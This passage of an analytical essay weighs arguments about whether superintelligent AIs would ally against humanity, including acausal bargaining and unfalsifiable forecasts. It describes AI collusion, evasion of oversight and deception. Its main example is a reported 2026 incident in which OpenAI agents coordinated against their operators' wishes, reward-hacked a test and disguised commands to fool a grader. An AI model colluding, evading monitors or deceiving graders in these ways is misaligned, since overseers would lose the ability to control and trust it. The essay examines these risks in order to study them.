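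Humans are also easy to observe. An AI that has read their records and watched them decide already knows what they chose, so unless it is updateless, it learns almost nothing about them from its own choice. It would know much less about what a rival superintelligence or a distant alien had decided, so its own choice could give it more evidence about them.

Soares describes how an AI might exploit this difference. It could add an obscure component to its mind that another superintelligence would understand but a human would miss. The AI could then cooperate with everyone who can find the component and cheat everyone else.

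A general bargain could also split into smaller ones, as in the game between two AIs and humanity. Treutlein shows that cooperation between two parties can leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Two superintelligences that each put some of their resources into the other's goal might need more land and energy, including some that people need to live, than either would have used alone.

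Distant agents might not correct this if most of them were also AIs that had replaced their makers. Suppose only 1% of the agents that an AI considers possible partners care about people. By Treutlein's condition, they would have to give it more than 99 planets for each planet it gave up. Matolcsi's offer of ten wouldn't be enough, but a civilization that controlled billions of planets could easily raise it.

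## Is it worth reasoning about agents nobody has observed?

If a civilization in another galaxy offered an AI ten planets, nobody could check whether it would hand them over or whether the AI would take the offer seriously. Critics think much of the debate about superintelligence also rests on claims nobody can check. How serious this problem is depends on whether the agent is an AI nobody has built yet, a mind elsewhere in the universe, or a merely possible mind.

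People can prepare for AIs that don't exist yet by studying weaker ones, and they will eventually find out whose predictions were right. Minds elsewhere in the universe are harder to learn about. Astronomers can estimate how many planets might support life, but they can't observe what a mind wants if no signal from it can reach us. The only requirement for a merely possible mind, such as a simulator that rewards AIs for cruelty, is that someone can imagine it.

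Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences are AIs that nobody has built, and Oesterheld's art lover is a mind elsewhere. Matolcsi's simulators are harder to classify. They are only a possibility, but they would resemble our own descendants, and we know something about what our descendants might want.

### No feedback to correct mistakes

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that people who forecast human extinction from AI lack the feedback weather forecasters get within days. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but there are no similar cases of extinction. Astronomers can calculate the danger from large asteroids by extending the pattern they see in small ones, but no theory of AI allows such a calculation. That leaves personal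 judgement, which others might trust if the forecaster had a good record.

Narayanan and Kapoor show how little a good forecasting record would prove. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, their forecasts differ on one event in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point. The better forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to have a 95% chance of scoring higher. Someone could therefore exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand and still have an excellent record.

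Discussion doesn't seem to settle these questions either. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and skilled forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other about such risks, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster at 0.38%. Even among the AI experts, a quarter said 12% or more and a quarter said 0.25% or less.

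*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies that stating probabilities makes people accountable, because others can track who is usually right about AI progress. This works well for questions that someone can settle next year, but much less well for a rare or final event, as the example of the two forecasters shows.

Paul Christiano raises a similar problem in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. If the past twenty years supported Yudkowsky's intuitions about AI, he argues, those intuitions should produce better predictions than other people's, and he offers to compete on any questions Yudkowsky chooses. He thinks Yudkowsky was wrong when he predicted that physicists were mistaken about the Higgs boson and that real AI would probably come from a small group instead of a large industry. If the support comes from arguments instead,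 Christiano wants Yudkowsky to set them out in detail.

Christiano still sees a role for reasoning without experiments. He expects people to be "unusually reliant on careful reasoning" for some of the biggest questions about AI. Companies can build profitable AI without making it safe at higher levels of ability, so ordinary commercial failures won't force them to find the answers.

### Pascal's many gods

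In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence, because an infinite reward, however unlikely, outweighs anything they might give up. A standard reply is that there could also be a god who rewards unbelievers. Any positive probability multiplied by an infinite reward is infinite, so betting on either god has the same infinite expected value, even if one is a million times more likely than the other.

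Finite rewards avoid that problem, but someone then has to estimate the probabilities. This weakens the argument about simulated tests, since testers who reward an AI for harming humans could cancel out those who reward it for sparing them. When the minds are merely possible, anyone can keep reversing the conclusion by inventing more of them.

Some people find this kind of reasoning distressing. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* reports that about once a month, LessWrong's moderators meet a new user who is afraid of Roko's basilisk or something like it. The basilisk is a hypothetical future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist but didn't help to create it. The many-gods reply applies here, because a different AI might punish the people who did help. But when other members explained why there was no need to worry, the new users often raised a special case the explanation hadn't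 covered.

This objection is weaker against cooperation with minds elsewhere. In a comment on *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, which is about the kind of cooperation Oesterheld and Treutlein describe, one reader argues that such cooperation isn't a Pascalian bet. Suppose a trillion agents face similar choices, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of making a difference by helping. If all of them help, the number who make a difference will almost certainly be within a few thousand of a million.

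This deals with bad luck, but a large number of agents can't make it more certain that those agents exist or reason alike. The commenter also accepts that similar agents tend to make similar mistakes, so their efforts could all fail together.

### Conclusions that depend on the assumptions

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, call the approach of Yudkowsky and Soares "more theology than science". They object that the two build elaborate theories about enormously powerful beings that don't exist, support these theories with long chains of abstract reasoning, and explain them through parables. Barnett and his co-authors founded Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. They would lose business if governments stopped AI development, but their argument still deserves an answer.

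They ask for a theory that also makes predictions about weaker AIs, so that someone could show it was wrong without needing evidence from a superintelligence, which would be unreasonable to ask for.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AIs to captive dragons that will one day "look at each other and nod" before roasting their captors, however slowly they grew up. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer. The nod is also an agreement to act together, and Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that AIs could reach one.

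The results of the bargaining models in this debate also depend on their assumptions. An AI choosing between a rival and humanity chose a different ally when its utility grew with the square root of its share instead of in proportion to it. An AI that follows causal decision theory would never help a distant stranger, while one that follows evidential decision theory might.

Longer arguments also accumulate more uncertainty. The case for AIs allying against humans has four premises and also requires the AIs to agree on one bargain. If each of these five steps independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. That is a reason to be less confident in predicting an alliance, but a weaker reason to feel safe, because AIs could harm people without forming one.

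Models like these can be useful even when they don't predict anything. The square-root example shows that an AI's attitude to risk matters a great deal, and Forethought's proposal to train AIs to dislike risk relies on the same idea. Knowing which trait to try to change is more useful to a developer than a forecast would have been.

### Time that could go to real systems

Researchers who study imagined superintelligences have less time to study the AIs that people use now. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that researchers know very little about how criminals and other attackers use AI. Barnett and colleagues think the most plausible future risks are those that have already appeared in a milder form. Their examples are sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (getting a high score without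 doing the task properly).

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk", meaning that the true risk might be zero and further research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. Early in 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the question. By contrast, the risk of nuclear war is uncertain mostly because events are unpredictable, and more observation wouldn't reduce that uncertainty much.

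The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to putting speculative risks in a separate category and then giving them low priority. The asteroid 2024 YR4 supports the objection, because astronomers resolved the uncertainty about whether it would hit Earth by tracking it more closely.

Choosing only problems that are easy to study is also risky. Christiano and Yudkowsky, who disagree about much else, both complain that safety researchers favour problems where they can make visible progress, whether or not that progress would prevent a disaster.

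Theory about AIs that nobody has built can also lead to experiments. In 2004, Tennenholtz described programs that read each other's code, long before anyone could try the idea on a language model. Researchers have since had models write such programs and play them against each other. Theories about merely possible minds have no prospect of leading to experiments, so spending a researcher's time on them is much harder to justify.

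### Deciding before the evidence arrives

Yudkowsky gives his main reason for not waiting in point 37 of *AGI Ruin*. Young scientists often start out too optimistic about a hard problem and become more realistic by learning from their failures. For example, the organizers of a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College thought a carefully chosen group could make significant progress in a single summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. If the first big failure kills everyone, nobody will be left to learn from it, so Yudkowsky wants people to be as pessimistic as veterans before that failure happens.

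Barnett and colleagues reply that AIs won't jump from harmless to unstoppable. They give Microsoft as an example of something in between, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar stage, in which people can notice problems and correct them. This is a good reason to expect some warning, but it doesn't show that lessons from that stage will still apply to an AI that could take over.

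Christiano takes a position between these two. He agrees with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first attempt that really matters, but he thinks they can learn a lot from experiments and failures before then. For example, researchers can use AIs too weak to cause a catastrophe to study how an AI might pretend to be well behaved.

An example with invented numbers shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a disaster that would cause a loss of 100 units, and a precaution that uses 1 unit would prevent it. Suppose also that someone who waits will act only if clear evidence of the danger arrives in time, which has probability *w* if the danger is real. The average loss from waiting is then 5 × (1 − *w*) + 0.05 × *w* units, which is less than the 1 unit used by acting now only if *w* is above about 81%.

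Narayanan and Kapoor would object that the 5% is a guess. They accept that clear evidence of an existential risk might come too late, and they don't object to forecasting such risks as an academic exercise. But they don't think governments should restrict people's freedom based on numbers that nobody can justify. They prefer measures that would help whoever turns out to be right, such as early warning systems, whistleblower protection and mandatory accident reporting. Properly isolating OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would have been one such measure.

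Some choices are harder, such as whether to release powerful models openly. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that doing so could spread power more evenly if AI develops like earlier technologies, but could also make a superintelligence harder to control.

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that some predictions need very little detail. In their example of a city owned by mice, we only need to notice that the arrangement is unstable. They admit that such predictions aren't certain.

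The prediction about the mice also relies on more evidence than it seems to. People know a great deal about humans and mice, including that humans want houses and that mice can't stop humans from taking them. Nobody knows as much about superintelligences. A prediction with no date is also hard to refute, since someone can always say the collapse is still to come. It becomes more useful if the people making it say what they expect to see first.

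The same difficulty can affect optimists. If two people agree about how every AI weaker than humanity will behave and disagree only about superintelligence, nothing that happens before superintelligence can favour either view. Some sceptics, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, have made predictions that can be tested sooner. *AI is not normal technology* argues that their predictions about AI's skill at forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will.

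### Critch's case for ordinary decency

Andrew Critch, who proved the version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, thinks it is worth reasoning about distant minds but rejects the more alarming conclusions. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), he argues that people worry too much about bargains with one particular alien or AI, and that a civilization would do better to work out which norms a great many civilizations could accept.

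In the usual story, civilizations study each other through simulations within simulations. Critch thinks proofs would be much more efficient, and he points to a result called Payor's Lemma. Let *x* mean "everyone supports the norm", and let □ again mean "there is a proof that". Suppose everyone will support the norm if they can prove that provable support would lead to actual support, or □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. The rest takes six lines:

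1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*), by logic alone.
2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*), because anyone with a proof of *x* can use line 1 to get a proof of □*x* → *x*.
3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, by assumption.
4. □*x* → *x*, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□*x* → *x*), because lines 1 to 4 prove □*x* → *x*.
6. *x*, from lines 3 and 5.

The complaint that nothing corrects mistakes applies to the assumption in line 3, because nobody can find out whether distant civilizations are disposed to support norms in this way. It doesn't apply to the argument's logic, which anyone can check.

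Critch's best guess is that the shared norms would include respect for boundaries, such as skin, fences, firewalls and national borders, so aliens, for example, should get our consent before visiting Earth. He does not argue for this at length. He also thinks that species would be unlikely to agree to a rule against their own existence, since most existing species want to go on existing.

In a comment, Wei Dai asked why civilizations would settle on norms instead of merging their utility functions. Critch answered that a merger needs rules about boundaries too. For instance, a partner might have exaggerated its preferences to get more out of the deal, so each side has to decide whether and how far to merge. Dai also suspected that many of the participants would be misaligned AIs that had escaped their makers' control. Another commenter expected aggressive expanders to hold the most resources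 and therefore the most influence.

These doubts are serious, because a rule that protects the parties to an agreement needn't protect the species they replaced. Critch himself strongly suspects that AIs wouldn't automatically discover and obey such norms, and he says the norms don't solve the problem of AI safety. He hopes instead that thinking about them might make people a little kinder to each other.

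### How the forecasts of 2022 have done

Yudkowsky and Christiano both made claims in 2022 about how AIs would cooperate. The attack on Hugging Face and the experiments described earlier now provide some evidence about those claims.

| Forecast from 2022 | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: sufficiently advanced AIs will coordinate when people try to play them off against each other | About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart worked together, but about 95% were copies of one model, and their aims hardly conflicted |
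| Yudkowsky: they will do so by reasoning about each other's code | The agents sent ordinary messages. Models have used each other's code to cooperate in games that researchers designed for the purpose |
| Christiano: reading code won't matter much for early cooperation, and AIs will judge each other mainly by behaviour | The agents relied on messages, earlier cases and digital signatures |
| Christiano: developers can train AIs to be an effective check on each other | The attack doesn't test this, because nobody had trained the agents to police each other |

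Christiano was right about how early cooperation would work, and Yudkowsky was right that AIs might coordinate against the wishes of the people running them. Many plans for using one AI to check another had to assume this wouldn't happen. But Yudkowsky's forecast was about AIs with different goals that are advanced enough to reason about each other's code, so the behaviour of less advanced near-copies can't confirm or refute it. Christiano complained in 2022 that Yudkowsky's predictions "only kick in at some later point", which makes his record very hard to judge.

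Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that superintelligences with different goals would ally. They might give an incident like this one an 80% chance of happening if that were true and a 60% chance if it weren't, since copies could cooperate either way. After the incident, their estimate should rise to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3), or about 57%. If they thought the incident was equally likely in both cases, their estimate shouldn't change.

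The attack also gives Barnett and colleagues some support. They had named reward hacking as a plausible risk eight months earlier, and the agents were trying to cheat on a test. They had also argued that when AIs misbehave, they do so in recognizably human ways. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the agents pressed each other to make sacrifices "in a very human way". This resemblance isn't entirely reassuring, because people also band together to do harm.

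The attack fits less well with their comparison of friendly AIs to a colleague who brings cookies to the office. They argue that, without specific evidence, it would be absurd to suspect such a colleague of planning a mass poisoning. But Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agents' records contained commands that an agent had deliberately disguised, mostly in small tests. The agents were trying to fool an automated grader, not people, but people would use the same records to check on them.

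Before the investigation, Cotra assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and wanted the answers to their tasks. Cotra didn't foresee the scale of the messaging or the agents' willingness to help each other. Even a specialist who knew the general arguments about whether AIs would cooperate had little idea what that cooperation would look like.

In late August 2026, Cotra also forecast that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be able to run a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. The forecast has a date, but it may still be hard to check, since a successful operation would leave little evidence.

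### What present models can't show

Nobody has yet observed powerful AIs with incompatible goals deciding whether to trust each other when one of them could lose everything. So we don't know whether a pact between them would survive a better offer from humans, or last after they had won.

Trends among current models don't settle the matter either. In some of the experiments described earlier, larger or newer models showed less favouritism. If that trend continued, superintelligences might have little loyalty to each other. But very capable agents organized the attack on Hugging Face, so superintelligences might organize very well. Both could be true, since an alliance requires organization but not loyalty.

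Today's models learned much of their behaviour from human writing and from companies' training them to be helpful and sometimes to work in teams. A superintelligence might be trained differently or redesign itself. It could lose the human-like reluctance to harm others or the tendency to conform, and these changes would affect its alliances in opposite ways.

Researchers could gather some evidence by training models to pursue conflicting goals, letting them inspect each other to varying degrees, and rewarding any model that exposed a plot. Yudkowsky's forecast would look weaker if the models kept betraying each other even when they could verify each other's promises, and stronger if they formed stable pacts and turned down generous human offers. But no safe experiment can give an AI a real chance to take over the world, and a model that recognized the chance as fake might have good reason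 to betray its partners in the test and side with them later.
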